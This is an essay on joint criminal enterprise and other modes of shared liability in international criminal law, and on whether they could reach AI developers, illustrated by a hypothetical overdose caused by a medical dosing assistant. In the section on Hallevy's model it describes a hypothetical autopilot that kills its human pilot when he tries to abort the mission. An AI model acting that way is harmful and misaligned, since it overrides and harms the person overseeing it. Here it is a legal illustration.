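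*Amicus Curiae Brief of Professor Antonio Cassese and Members of the Journal* (Cassese, Fan and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest defence of JCE, supporting all three forms. The Cambodia court had invited Cassese to advise it in 2008 in the case of Kaing Guek Eav, alias Duch, who ran a prison where more than 12,000 people died. Cassese, the ICTY's first president, was an interested party because he had taken part in the Tadić ruling. Another defendant tried to have him disqualified for this reason, but the judges held that the defendant had no standing because they were not a party to Duch's case.

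### Guilty of murder for foreseeing it

The most common objection concerns fault:

1. A conviction should match the person's own fault for the crime it names.
2. Someone who intends a killing is more at fault than someone who merely realises that it might happen.
3. Extended JCE convicts both of committing murder and exposes both to the same sentence.

It follows that courts convict the person who only foresaw the killing of more than he is guilty of.

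The case against extended joint criminal enterprise (JCE) starts from the principle that criminal liability must rest on individual wrongdoing, which hardly anyone disputes. Danner and Martinez (2005), in *Guilty Associations*, call this the most important principle that international criminal law took from domestic law, and the Tadić judges endorsed it themselves. Jens David Ohlin and Kai Ambos both argued in 2007 that extended JCE violates it. Ohlin identified liability for foreseeable crimes as one of three conceptual problems with JCE.

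Perova clarifies the mismatch by comparing extended JCE with aiding and abetting, as the ICTY defined it. She considers only what each rule requires in relation to the crime of which the defendant is convicted.

| | Aiding and abetting | Extended JCE |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Substantial, to the crime itself | Significant, to the common plan |
| Awareness | That one's acts assist, and that a crime will probably follow | That the further crime might follow |
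| The court's label | Helper | Perpetrator |
| Sentence | Generally lower | No reduction for leaving the act to others |

Prosecutors thus have to prove less about the killing to obtain the heavier conviction.

Cassese and colleagues reply that taking part in the plan itself adds to the person's fault. Suppose some robbers agree to hold up a bank with fake guns, so that nobody gets killed. One of them secretly brings a real gun, another notices, and the gunman shoots and kills a cashier. In their view, the robber who noticed is guilty of murder, while those who didn't know about the gun are guilty only of armed robbery. He could have warned the others, taken the gun away or left, but he went ahead with a crime that gave the gunman the opportunity to kill.

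Foreseeing a death is not always culpable, as a surgeon may foresee one too. The robber's risk is inexcusable because he took it to commit a robbery. Perova objects that this counts the robbery twice, since the court convicts him of it separately. But the robbery can explain why the risk was unjustified without his being punished twice for robbing. It cannot turn recklessness into an intention to kill, so the argument for holding him liable supports a conviction for something like manslaughter better than one for murder.

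Cassese and colleagues also attack the second step. They cite *Tison* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court reasoned that reckless indifference to human life can be as shocking as an intention to kill. That is plausible for a torturer who does not care whether the victim survives. But the court was considering people who play a major part in a crime they know carries a grave risk of death, and extended JCE requires neither a major part nor a grave risk.

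The brief's examples are also more persuasive than the rule it defends, because the people in them know something definite about a particular colleague. The robber has seen the real gun. In another example, soldiers hold women in degrading conditions, knowing that a comrade with several rape convictions has said he will rape prisoners if he gets the chance. Elsewhere the brief lowers the standard to what a person "of reasonable prudence" could predict, and in 2009 the ICTY required only awareness of a possibility. A good argument for punishing the robber who saw the gun does not extend to someone who knew only that robberies sometimes go wrong.

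British judges defended the similar rule in English law on practical grounds. In 1997 Lord Steyn argued that juries could hardly ever be sure that an accomplice wanted the victim dead, and that joint crimes "only too readily" escalate. Lord Hutton conceded that it was illogical to require less of the accomplice than of the killer, but he thought the public needed protection from gangs. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *Jogee*. Defenders of extended liability tend to conflate the claim that the rule helps control crime with the claim that it gives defendants what they deserve, and Hutton's concession is still useful for separating the two.

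### Unequal parts, one verdict

Ohlin also objected that JCE treats all members of an enterprise as equally culpable. A member who designs a campaign deserves a different amount of blame from one who guards a door, yet the court declares that both committed the crime. The principle at stake is fair labelling, which means that the name of a conviction should convey how serious the person's own wrong was. Under extended JCE, a court can convict someone of genocide even if that person killed nobody and did not want to destroy any group.

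Supporters of extended liability reply that courts often cannot find out who did what. Cassese and colleagues point out that the participants in a group crime play different parts, and that evidence of each person's part may be impossible to get, especially when a crowd did the killing. If judges had to establish every part before convicting anyone, the group's members would benefit from the confusion they created. Judges can still adjust each person's sentence after the verdict. A British military court did so at Almelo in 1945, giving its lightest sentences to the men who had waited by the car during a killing.

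Missing evidence is a good reason for a rule like JCE in a case like Jaskići, but not for giving the same label to a defendant whose part the court knows was small. Adjusting sentences protects such a defendant only if judges do it. In 2014 the ICTY's appeal judges held in Đorđević that it was wrong to suggest adjusting a sentence because the defendant had not personally committed the crimes. This is defensible for leaders, since the organiser of a massacre may deserve more punishment than the man who shoots. But Perova observes that the judges did not seem to distinguish basic from extended JCE in sentencing either. They started from the high sentence that goes with committing the crime and could raise it further for a large role.

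### Drawing the boundary of the group

JCE makes people liable for one another's crimes because they belong to the same enterprise, so it matters a great deal who counts as a member. Courts have set no limit on an enterprise's size, which gives the prosecutor a strong incentive to describe it broadly in the indictment. Danner and Martinez conclude that JCE can lapse into guilt by association unless judges define the enterprise, and the defendant's relationship to it, more precisely. A joke that the initials stand for "just convict everyone" appears in the title of a 2006 article by Mohamed Badar.

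Danner and Martinez also worried about who else would adopt the doctrine. The US government had just charged the first Guantanamo detainees before military commissions, using a very similar theory. Human rights advocates may applaud a broad version of JCE when an international court uses it against people involved in ethnic cleansing, but regret it when a government argues that anyone who gives any support to a loosely defined terrorist organisation is liable for all its members' crimes.

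Perova uses an example to show how far extended liability can reach. A commander obeys an order to take control of an area by all necessary means, including pillage. His own soldiers do nothing wrong, but soldiers under another commander commit murder. The order is evidence of a common plan, and murder is a foreseeable result of sending armed men to pillage. The first commander may therefore be guilty of those murders.

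O'Rourke (2006), in *Joint Criminal Enterprise and Brđanin*, defends this broad reach by arguing that mass crimes are equally broad. O'Rourke argues that the Brđanin trial judges made JCE resemble traditional conspiracy by requiring an agreement between the defendant and the killers, and that this weakened its ability to describe crimes in which many people perform separate but connected parts.

Cassese and colleagues rely on the good sense of professional judges. Their example is the court martial of seven British soldiers in 2005 for the murder of an Iraqi civilian. The prosecution could not say which of them had killed him. The judge ruled that soldiers who had been carrying out lawful duties, such as securing the area, could be guilty only if they had joined in or encouraged the unlawful violence and could foresee that it would kill or seriously harm the victim. The judge found too little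 evidence of this and directed the court to acquit all seven.

They would also leave out people with trivial jobs. In a prison camp, the clerk who registers inmates may be liable if he knows of the abuse and willingly helps run the place, but those who sweep the hallways or do the laundry are not. They include the clerk because, they argue, anyone with a task of some consequence could leave, so whoever stays must share the criminal intent. That inference is doubtful, since people stay in jobs out of fear or for the wages. It also leads to the remaining item on Ohlin's list, liability for people who contribute to a group without intending to further its criminal purpose.

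O'Rourke is right that a rule for mass crimes has to cover people who never met each other. Such a rule could still require prosecutors to prove what each defendant did for the enterprise and intended by doing it. In the court martial, the judge rejected a weak case, but that would not stop a less careful judge from accepting one.

### Thin precedents

The last objection is that a few post-war trials cannot have made extended JCE part of customary law by the 1970s, and it is the one that persuaded the Cambodia court. Schomburg, who had presided at Stakić's trial, welcomed the decision with "great relief" in a commentary for Cambodia Tribunal Monitor (2010). He regretted only that the judges had assumed that JCE existed in international law at all.

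The Tadić judges' use of English law was also careless. They quoted *Anderson and Morris*, a 1960s case, to show that partners in a joint enterprise are liable even for its unusual consequences. Perova points out that they left out the rest of the sentence, under which a partner is not liable when another "goes beyond what has been tacitly agreed".

Cassese and colleagues answer that customary rules on war can arise from less state practice than other customary rules. They refer to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty and keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" where no written rule applies. They infer that a moral need, together with the legal views of some states, may be enough to create a rule. They also cite the 1945 Nuremberg Charter, which made participants in a common plan responsible for "all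 acts performed by any persons in execution of such plan".

Neither point does much to support extended liability. Acts that carry out a plan fall under the basic form of joint criminal enterprise, and the dispute is about acts outside the plan. The Martens Clause exists to protect people in war, and it seems perverse to use it to lower the standard for deciding what a defendant could have known to be criminal.

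The closest parallel they offer from national law is a French case in which seven people planned to kidnap a man and obtain compromising documents. Five of them went to his house, found that he was out and killed five other people there. One of the planners, who had given instructions but taken no part in the killings, argued that nobody could have predicted them, but France's highest court held him responsible as an accomplice. This looks like extended liability, but the judgment dates from 1984, five years after the Khmer Rouge lost power, so nobody in Cambodia in the 1970s could have known about it.

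At least one person involved in the ICTY's ruling came to agree with the critics about whether customary law allowed convictions under JCE without proof of intent. *JCE Redux* (Karnavas, 2020) quotes him on "an error of the Tribunal, to which he was a party".

### Five repairs

Critics and defenders have proposed several ways to repair extended JCE, and another of Perova's examples helps compare them. An army plans to remove a group of people from a territory. A man provides the vehicle that carries them away, and soldiers kill some of them during the operation. He foresaw that this might happen, but his vehicle played no part in the killings. If contributing to the removal is enough, he has committed murder under extended JCE.

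Danner and Martinez would require a substantial contribution to the enterprise's common objective. This would exclude people with marginal roles and so limit how widely a prosecutor can define the group. The requirement would probably not help the man with the vehicle, because the removal depended on him. Perova suggests requiring a more serious contribution to the further crime itself, which would clear him of murder. It might also have cleared Tadić, since nobody knew what he had contributed to the five deaths. Under either proposal, foresight would still be enough to convict those who did contribute, unless judges also raised the mental element, as Perova recommends.

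A legislature could instead create a lesser offence for people who join a criminal plan and knowingly accept the risk of a death. Some critics have compared their fault to that of manslaughter. Creating this offence is the best answer to the objection about fault, because both the verdict and the sentence would reflect what the man with the vehicle did. But it does not settle who belongs to the group, so a prosecutor who describes the enterprise broadly could convict just as many people, though of a less serious offence.

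Elies van Sliedregt and Héctor Olásolo have proposed treating extended JCE as a form of accomplice liability. Ohlin would go further and divide JCE into perpetrating a joint enterprise and aiding one. Either change would make the label more accurate and separate the main actors from minor ones. But if foresight is still enough for liability, the man with the vehicle becomes an accomplice to murders he did nothing to assist. Ordinary aiding and abetting avoids this because its requirements are stricter, but the Tadić judges found it too narrow for group crime.

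Danner and Martinez would not allow the extended form for special-intent crimes such as genocide. Cassese took the same view in a 2007 article, as the Lebanon tribunal later did with him presiding. He thought it logically impossible to combine mere foresight with a crime that requires a special aim, and suggested charging the defendant with aiding that crime or with a lesser one. Excluding special-intent crimes removes the widest gap between state of mind and conviction, but it does not help the man with the vehicle. Perova asks why anyone who objects to the gap for genocide should accept it for murder, which also requires intent. The problem is smaller where the plan already included serious violence, because under the ICTY's definition an intention to cause serious injury can be enough for murder. Where the plan did not, Cassese defended the gap mainly on grounds of public policy, as Lord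 Hutton had.

The last proposal is to make lower sentences compulsory. Ambos argued that extended JCE violates the principle of culpability unless the sentence reflects a defendant's smaller contribution, and van Sliedregt wanted different sentences for the basic and extended forms. A compulsory reduction would give defendants the protection that Cassese and colleagues say they already have. The man with the vehicle would spend less time in prison, but he would still be convicted of murder, and the group could be as large as before.

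These repairs can be combined. A lesser offence that also required a substantial contribution would answer most of the objections about fault, labelling and loose membership. But courts could no longer say that someone like Tadić committed murder, and much of the point of the Tadić judgment was to say so.

### Five questions for any rule

A legislature that writes a rule for future conduct does not need precedents, so the objection about custom does not apply. The rest of the dispute suggests five questions to ask about any rule that divides responsibility among several people or companies.

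1. What did they share? The best argument for extended JCE is that the members took a risk for the sake of a crime. It does not apply to companies like those in the dosing case, which share only contracts and a lawful product, so a rule that covers them needs some other justification.

2. How much did each contribute, and to what? The man with the vehicle contributed a great deal to the removal and nothing to the killings. In the same way, the innocent second data supplier may have contributed half of the assistant's training data and still have had no part in the overdose.

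3. What did each know? The company that ignored a complaint about wrong units resembles the robber who saw the real gun, provided somebody there read the complaint. A company that knows only that medical software sometimes makes mistakes is more like a robber who knows that robberies can go wrong. A rule that asks only what was foreseeable treats them alike.

4. Which harms does the rule cover? Cassese and colleagues would limit extended liability to crimes that are broadly in line with the agreed one. They cite an Italian ruling of 1949 that a man who had hired two others to beat somebody up was not responsible when they also robbed the victim. By the same reasoning, the seller of the faulty dosing data might answer for overdoses but not for a leak of patients' records from the same assistant.

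5. Does the consequence depend on the degree of fault? A rule can vary the name of the offence, the sentence or, in civil law, the share of the damages. The ICTY's practice suggests that this should be compulsory, because judges may not do it otherwise. If the hospital has to pay the injured patient's whole loss, the answer depends on whether it can recover the other companies' shares from them.

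## Could war-crimes liability rules reach AI developers?

Several legal scholars have proposed applying war-crimes rules to people who build AI systems. Most of their work concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A soldier who shoots a civilian is responsible for the shot, but when a weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers have made part of the decision that the soldier would have made. Winter (2021) argues in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* that extended JCE can make those programmers criminally liable.

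Winter arrives at extended JCE by elimination. A programmer who deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians is already guilty of a war crime, but programmers gain nothing by doing this, and their colleagues would probably notice. Aiding and abetting looks more promising, and other scholars have compared developers with the people who supplied Zyklon B gas to the Nazis. Winter rejects it because the Tadić judges described a helper's acts as "specifically directed" to assisting a particular crime, and programmers seldom have a particular crime in mind. That leaves extended JCE, which Winter divides into five criteria.

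### The five criteria

First, the programmer and the person who commits the crime must share a common criminal purpose. Winter accepts that a lawful plan that later goes wrong is not enough. The programmer must also belong to the group that shares the purpose. Programmers in the armed forces do, since they wear a uniform and take orders. Employees of defence contractors may, depending on how closely they work with the military. The clearest case among them is an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems seconded to the UK Ministry of Defence. Programmers at general commercial companies usually do not belong, because their software may end up in countries with which they have no connection.

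This sorts programmers by their links with an army, but an army is not a criminal group. Winter says that the common purpose of military programmers will probably be "to prepare to engage enemy forces", which is lawful. Winter also gives the example of invading another state, but under the ICC's statute only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action are liable for aggression. The example that works is an army that uses autonomous weapons to drive out an ethnic group. A programmer who knowingly joined that campaign would be in much the same position as Stakić, the local leader in Prijedor. The criterion is not met when a weapon used in a lawful operation mistakes civilians for fighters, the kind of error behind worries about a responsibility gap.

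The second criterion is that another member of the group commits a further crime outside the plan. Winter expects this crime to be a breach of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, or of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Winter says a breach "by design or by accident" would be enough, but also that prosecutors must prove the guilty mind of the commander who used the weapon. These statements conflict, because a pure accident is not a war crime.

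Third, the further crime must have been a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. Winter proposes that courts start by presuming that military programmers foresee violations, because autonomous weapons cannot yet reliably recognise, for example, that an enemy is surrendering. Courts would presume that general commercial programmers do not foresee violations, though prosecutors could prove otherwise. There would be no presumption for contractors, because their circumstances vary too much.

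The presumption against military programmers is hard to reconcile with a fair trial. In Stakić, the ICTY required that the crime be foreseeable "to the accused in particular", and the ICC's statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof. Working for the military is also a poor guide to what a programmer knows. A military programmer who writes fuel-monitoring software may know nothing about targeting, while a commercial team may know exactly when its image-recognition software fails. Winter also concedes that developers often write software before anyone has planned how to use it, so they can hardly foresee the consequences.

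Some scholars think autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee their errors. Winter replies that these weapons may prove more predictable than soldiers, and cites AlphaGo, a program that won 99.8% of its games against rival programs at the board game Go. That is weak evidence about war, where the rules and surroundings are not fixed. Winter has a better reply, also from Stakić. The local authorities had let a platoon that included men with criminal records escort convoys of prisoners. Nobody could have predicted which prisoners the guards would kill, but the guards were likely to harm some of them. Someone who knows that a weapon often misidentifies people is in a similar position, even if nobody can predict its next mistake.

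The fourth criterion is that the accused was personally aware of the risk. Winter distinguishes programmers of "critical" functions, which can kill or injure, from those who work on navigation or communications, and expects many cases against the second group to fail. People who teach software to recognise uniforms learn where it goes wrong. Winter compares such errors to those of a weeding robot, which can fail to recognise a weed if a beetle has eaten part of a leaf. Personal awareness is a better test than the presumptions because it depends on what the accused learned from their own work.

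Finally, the accused must have acted in furtherance of the common purpose. Ordinary lawful work can count, but the contribution must be significant. Most programmers are easy to replace, so Winter would not convict them merely for keeping silent. Proving who contributed what is difficult when hundreds or thousands of people have worked on the software, often in different countries and for different purposes. Winter therefore wants weapons to carry recording devices, and wants states and companies to keep lists of everyone who worked on the weapons. Such lists would show who did what, but to prove what each person knew, prosecutors would also need complaints, test results and internal warnings.

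### Two mistakes about the case law

In Stakić, the appeal judges rejected only the trial judges' theory of joint control, as IRMCT's *Co-perpetratorship*, an entry in the tribunals' official case-law database, confirms. The ICTY then relied on the basic form of JCE. Winter sets that form aside partly on the mistaken ground that the appeal judges rejected it.

Because of this confusion, Winter treats joint control as a requirement of the basic form and concludes that almost no programmer could meet it. The basic form instead requires an intention that the crime take place. A programmer who shares the aims of a murderous campaign and writes its targeting software can be liable under the basic form, even without control over the weapons after launch. Winter is probably still right that the basic form would apply to few programmers, but the reason is that few of them intend a war crime to take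 place.

The other mistake concerns an objection by Mohamed Badar, who pointed out that a person accused of aiding and abetting has a better chance of acquittal than one accused under extended JCE, because prosecutors have to prove more knowledge. Winter calls this argument "peculiar" and argues that aiding and abetting requires more proof because it is the more serious crime, just as murder requires more proof than careless driving.

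Badar's objection stands because the tribunals treated aiding and abetting as less serious than co-perpetration. Case Matrix Network, a legal information service on international crimes, quotes their ruling that aiding and abetting "generally warrants lower sentences than responsibility as a co-perpetrator". According to IWPR's *Guilt for Genocide*, appeal judges reduced General Krstić's sentence to 35 years when they changed his conviction from genocide to aiding and abetting genocide.

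Winter replies more generally to critics that international courts convict too few people, noting that the ICC had counted only ten convictions. But so few convictions do not show that the standard of fault is too high, because courts also need suspects in custody, witnesses and the cooperation of governments.

### When nobody else has committed a crime

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, raises a more basic difficulty. Extended JCE makes one person liable for a crime another person committed. If a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians and no human has the guilty mind the crime requires, there is no crime for the programmer to be liable for. The weapon cannot commit one, because it is not a legal person and has no intentions in the criminal-law sense.

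Winter accepts part of this, conceding that the case against the programmer fails if the case against the commander does. But this undermines the claim that extended JCE closes a responsibility gap, because the doctrine only adds defendants when somebody else is already guilty of the deaths. There may still be good reason to punish a programmer along with a guilty commander, particularly if the programmer had more influence over what the weapon did, but that would divide responsibility rather than close a gap.

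Whether a commander is guilty may depend on the court. In one of Coco's examples, a general uses an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. Under the ICTY's case law, recklessness can be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty. The ICC's default rule requires intent and knowledge, which the general may have lacked. A programmer could therefore face extended liability for the same work under one body of law but not the other.

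Coco also thinks that a common criminal plan would be hard to prove. Developers, officers and operators know different things, and developers may finish their work years before anybody uses the weapon. Some could plausibly say they did not know how it would behave or how others would use it. Another, practical obstacle is that the ICC's statute does not mention JCE and, in Coco's view, few countries are likely to include it in the laws they pass to implement the statute.

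### Extended JCE and the overdose

An ordinary criminal court could in principle apply the same rules to the dosing case, although it is not a war crime. None of the companies would be liable under extended JCE, not even the data supplier that ignored a complaint about wrong units, because they share no criminal plan.

A legislature could try to fix this by no longer requiring a criminal purpose or a crime by someone else. Anyone who contributed significantly to the assistant, knowing it might give a dangerous dose, would then be liable for the patient's injury. This would cover the hospital managers, if they saw the danger in switching off the pharmacist's check, and the data supplier, if someone there had read and understood the complaint. It might also cover the trainer, which knew that fine-tuning can weaken reminders to double-check doses.

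But, like any rule based on foresight alone, it could also cover the innocent second data supplier. The fine-tuner would escape liability if its engineers had never thought about safety. If a careful company had listed possible dosing errors, that list would be evidence against it.

In the original doctrine, the criminal purpose makes the risk inexcusable. But hospitals and their suppliers have to take some risks to treat patients at all, so awareness of a risk does not make them culpable. A rule for lawful projects needs another test of which risks are acceptable, and the obvious one is whether each company took reasonable care.

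### Helping a crime

Winter was too quick to dismiss aiding and abetting. The ICTY did once require that help be specifically directed to the crime. *Prosecutor V. Perišić (ICTY)* (2017) describes how its appeal judges, in February 2013, overturned the conviction of General Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army, for aiding and abetting war crimes in Bosnia and Croatia. But other ICTY appeal judges rejected the requirement less than a year later, and Case Matrix Network quotes a ruling that the requirement is not part of customary law.

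Without that requirement, the rule can apply to developers who are far from the crime. Coco explains that the help must have a substantial effect but may be given long before the crime and from far away. Under customary law, knowing that one is assisting a crime may be enough, whereas the ICC's statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Coco's example is an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, recognising that others could misuse it. The government later uses it to round people up. The officer did not necessarily want this, so the outcome could depend on whether the court requires purpose or only knowledge. Even under the knowledge standard, liability is uncertain, because the officer knew that someone could misuse the system, not that someone would.

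Aiding and abetting has the advantage of not making the helper a perpetrator, but it requires that someone else commit a crime. In the dosing case, the most likely crime is reckless injury by the hospital managers who switched off the pharmacist's check. The Model Penal Code allows accomplice liability for reckless harm, but only if the accomplice meant to promote the conduct that caused it. The upstream companies had nothing to do with switching off the check, so none of them would be an accomplice.

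Article 25(3)(d) of the ICC's statute, which covers contributing to a group crime, is another possible basis for liability. Coco thinks it could apply to a technology supplier that maintains an AI system for a client knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. Nobody in the dosing case does this. In the variation where the head of the fine-tuning company and a hospital manager forge safety records, a manager at the trainer might discover the forgery and help them by supplying technical details for the false records. A rule modelled on Article 25(3)(d) would make that manager liable for contributing to the forgery, but not for the patient's injury, which the forgers did not intend.

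Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want to extend this kind of liability much further. They discuss Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel's army used to recommend targets in Gaza. Human analysts had to approve Lavender's recommendations, but reportedly often spent only about twenty seconds on each, mainly checking that the person was male. Scharf and Bazzy reasonably object to blaming only the analysts when their superiors had authorised such superficial checks. They propose treating the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator", and the people who built it or authorised its use as accessories if those people "knew or should have known" that they were helping to bypass legal safeguards.

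The proposal to extend war-crimes liability to AI developers relies mainly on the ICC's conviction of the militia leader Germain Katanga, which is interpreted as putting contribution and causation ahead of mental state. But that conviction depended on Katanga's knowledge of what the fighters intended. The provision he was convicted under, Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, also refers to a "group of persons", and an AI system is not a person. The proposal may be sensible as new law, but it is not an application of Katanga's case.

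Scharf and Bazzy add that accessory liability would remove developers' incentive to remain ignorant of how their systems work. That would be true only if the rule covered people who should have known, because under a rule requiring actual knowledge, developers could avoid liability by remaining ignorant.

### Developers as commanders

Under command responsibility, a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. This doctrine is attractive for AI because a military commander can be guilty without knowing of the crimes, if he should have known of them in the circumstances. Scharf and Bazzy would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their commanders would include operators and officers in the field, the developers who design a system, and the procurement officials who buy it. A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the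 system properly, and the duty to intervene would require ways to monitor and stop it. The duty to punish would apply to the humans responsible, since it makes no sense to discipline software.

Coco doubts that a weapon or an algorithm can be a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine requires that subordinates commit crimes, which machines cannot do, so it has the same problem as extended JCE. It also requires effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes or have them punished. A procurement official who signed a contract three years earlier lacks that ability. Coco accepts a narrower use of the doctrine, in which a commander is responsible for human subordinates who misuse an AI system.

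If a court accepted the idea of digital subordinates anyway, it would assign liability surprisingly well in the dosing case. The first data supplier, the fine-tuner and the hospital would be liable because each should have known of a danger and failed to take a reasonable step against it. So would the trainer, if it ought to have warned its customers. The second data supplier would not be liable, because there was nothing it should have done differently. But this result does not depend on command. The first data supplier never commanded the assistant, and could not have supervised it or switched it off after the sale. It differs from the second supplier because it was careless.

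Coco mentions that the fiction could be avoided by treating command responsibility as some lawyers do, as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty rather than a way of sharing in someone else's crime. It could then become a general duty to take feasible measures against certain harms, even when AI is involved, though Coco warns that the law would have to develop considerably.

### Hallevy's model

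In 2010 the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for AI. One of them, natural-probable-consequence liability, adapts an old rule about accomplices to cover programmers and users who did not intend the system to commit an offence but should have foreseen it. His example is an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him.

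The programmer's liability depends on what they intended. A negligent programmer is liable only for offences that require no more than negligence. But if the programmer was using the system to commit one crime and it committed another as a natural and probable consequence, Hallevy would hold the programmer liable for the second crime as if they had intended it.

The second branch closely resembles extended JCE and faces the same objection about fault. Suppose a fraudster sets the dosing assistant to recommend an expensive drug to patients who do not need it, and one of them suffers a serious reaction. The fraudster should have foreseen the reaction and deserves punishment for it, but calling the injury intentional would be false. Hallevy's rule is harsher than extended JCE in one respect, because the fraudster need not have been aware of the risk.

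In the dosing case as it stands, nobody intended a crime, so only the first branch applies. It could reach the fine-tuner and the hospital, which had the closest contact with the assistant, but only where the legislature has made negligently causing injury an offence. It is less clear whether it could reach the data supplier, because Hallevy had programmers and users in mind. This branch avoids Coco's difficulty, since the human can be guilty of a negligence offence even if the machine has committed no crime.

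### Offences of negligence

International criminal law rarely punishes negligence. Coco notes that people who test an AI weapon inadequately may therefore escape prosecution for international crimes, and suggests that lowering the threshold to negligence could make them liable. In 2019, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch decided against punishing AI systems themselves and preferred more modest changes, including new offences of negligently designing, testing or operating AI.

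Williams and Westlake (2025) go further in *A Taste of Armageddon*. To encourage responsible development, they propose holding developers of autonomous weapons strictly liable, even without fault. Scharf and Bazzy say this proposal relies partly on extended JCE, but point out that extended JCE requires a mental element, which they describe as negligence. In Stakić the ICTY instead called it "advertent recklessness", meaning that the accused must have been aware of the risk. Strict liability for the overdose would convict a fine-tuner that had run every reasonable test. It would also convict the innocent data supplier if the law counted data suppliers as developers.

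A negligence offence would suit the dosing case better, but much depends on how the legislature drafts it. One version would punish anyone whose gross carelessness in building or using an AI system causes serious injury. The fine-tuner could be guilty even if nobody there had thought about repeating the safety tests, and the data supplier even if nobody had opened the complaint. The second data supplier would not be liable. The trainer would still be hard to hold liable unless the law also required it to warn its customers. Coco similarly points out that weapons manufacturers do not typically owe a duty of care to the people their products might hit.

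Each defendant could also argue that a later company's carelessness caused the injury, because criminal courts sometimes treat a later person's decision as breaking the chain of causation. The hospital's decision to switch off the pharmacist's check would be an obvious candidate, and might lead to the acquittal of all three upstream companies.

The other version would punish the careless act itself, whether or not it hurt anyone. It could be an offence to conceal a known hazard from customers, or to sell a medical system without repeating the required safety tests. Prosecutors would not have to trace an injury back through several companies, and the offence would be named for what the defendant did, so the trainer would be guilty of withholding a warning rather than injuring a patient. But the legislature would have to decide in advance which tests and warnings to require. Companies could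 comply with too short a list and still be careless, while too long a list may expose people to prosecution for paperwork errors that endangered nobody.

Either version also needs a defendant. The ICC tries only individuals, but many national courts can convict companies. This matters in the dosing case because the fault may be spread among several employees. An engineer at the fine-tuning company may have asked for more time to test the assistant, and a manager may have refused without understanding why the tests were needed. Neither person alone may have been grossly negligent, although the company clearly failed to do what it should have. Prosecuting only the engineer, who released the assistant, would repeat the mistake of blaming whoever was closest to the harm, this time within the company.

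## Philosophical and formal accounts of shared responsibility

An engineer who released the dosing assistant and a manager who refused more time for tests can each be somewhat at fault without either seeming to deserve blame for the patient's injury. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands". He argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is "difficult even in principle" to work out who deserves the blame or credit for the results (quoted in Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*).

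That could mean either that it is hard to find out who did what, which better records would fix, or that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility even when all the facts are known. Only the second would be a responsibility gap. The dosing case appears to have no such gap, because once the facts are known, each of the four companies has a fault of its own. Some philosophers think AI makes such gaps common.

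### Why learning machines might leave nobody responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. Under these conditions, responsibility for an ordinary machine is divided between the manufacturer, who specifies what the machine will do, and the operator, who accepts responsibility for the results of using it as specified. If you burn down your house with a candle that works normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

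A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this division, because nobody can specify its behaviour in advance. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are a normal part of how they work, not a defect.

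The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Little of this applies to the dosing assistant, which did not change after its release and reproduced the wrong units in its training data. Two of Matthias's side remarks are more relevant. He grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning in the manual, and the complaint against the trainer is much the same. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so requiring an expert to check its results would defeat its purpose, whereas the hospital had a pharmacist and switched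 off the check.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. The right-hand column applies the paper's list to the dosing case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Every company has a valid excuse |
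| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell the patient why the assistant chose that dose |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot account for a dose set by a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | Each company leaves safety to the others |

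Bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning existed. AI adds more participants and makes their tools harder to understand.

Only the culpability gap leaves nobody to blame. In the other three gaps, somebody fails to perform a duty, which may itself be a reason for blame. A hospital that cannot explain its doses, for example, may be to blame for choosing to use a system it could not explain. The gap in active responsibility best fits the dosing case, and it existed before the patient arrived.

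### The case against a new gap

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a new responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard rejects the idea outright. Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to specify when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. Wood (2024) adds that almost every "autonomous" weapon will have people behind it who are obviously responsible for deciding to deploy it and for what follows.

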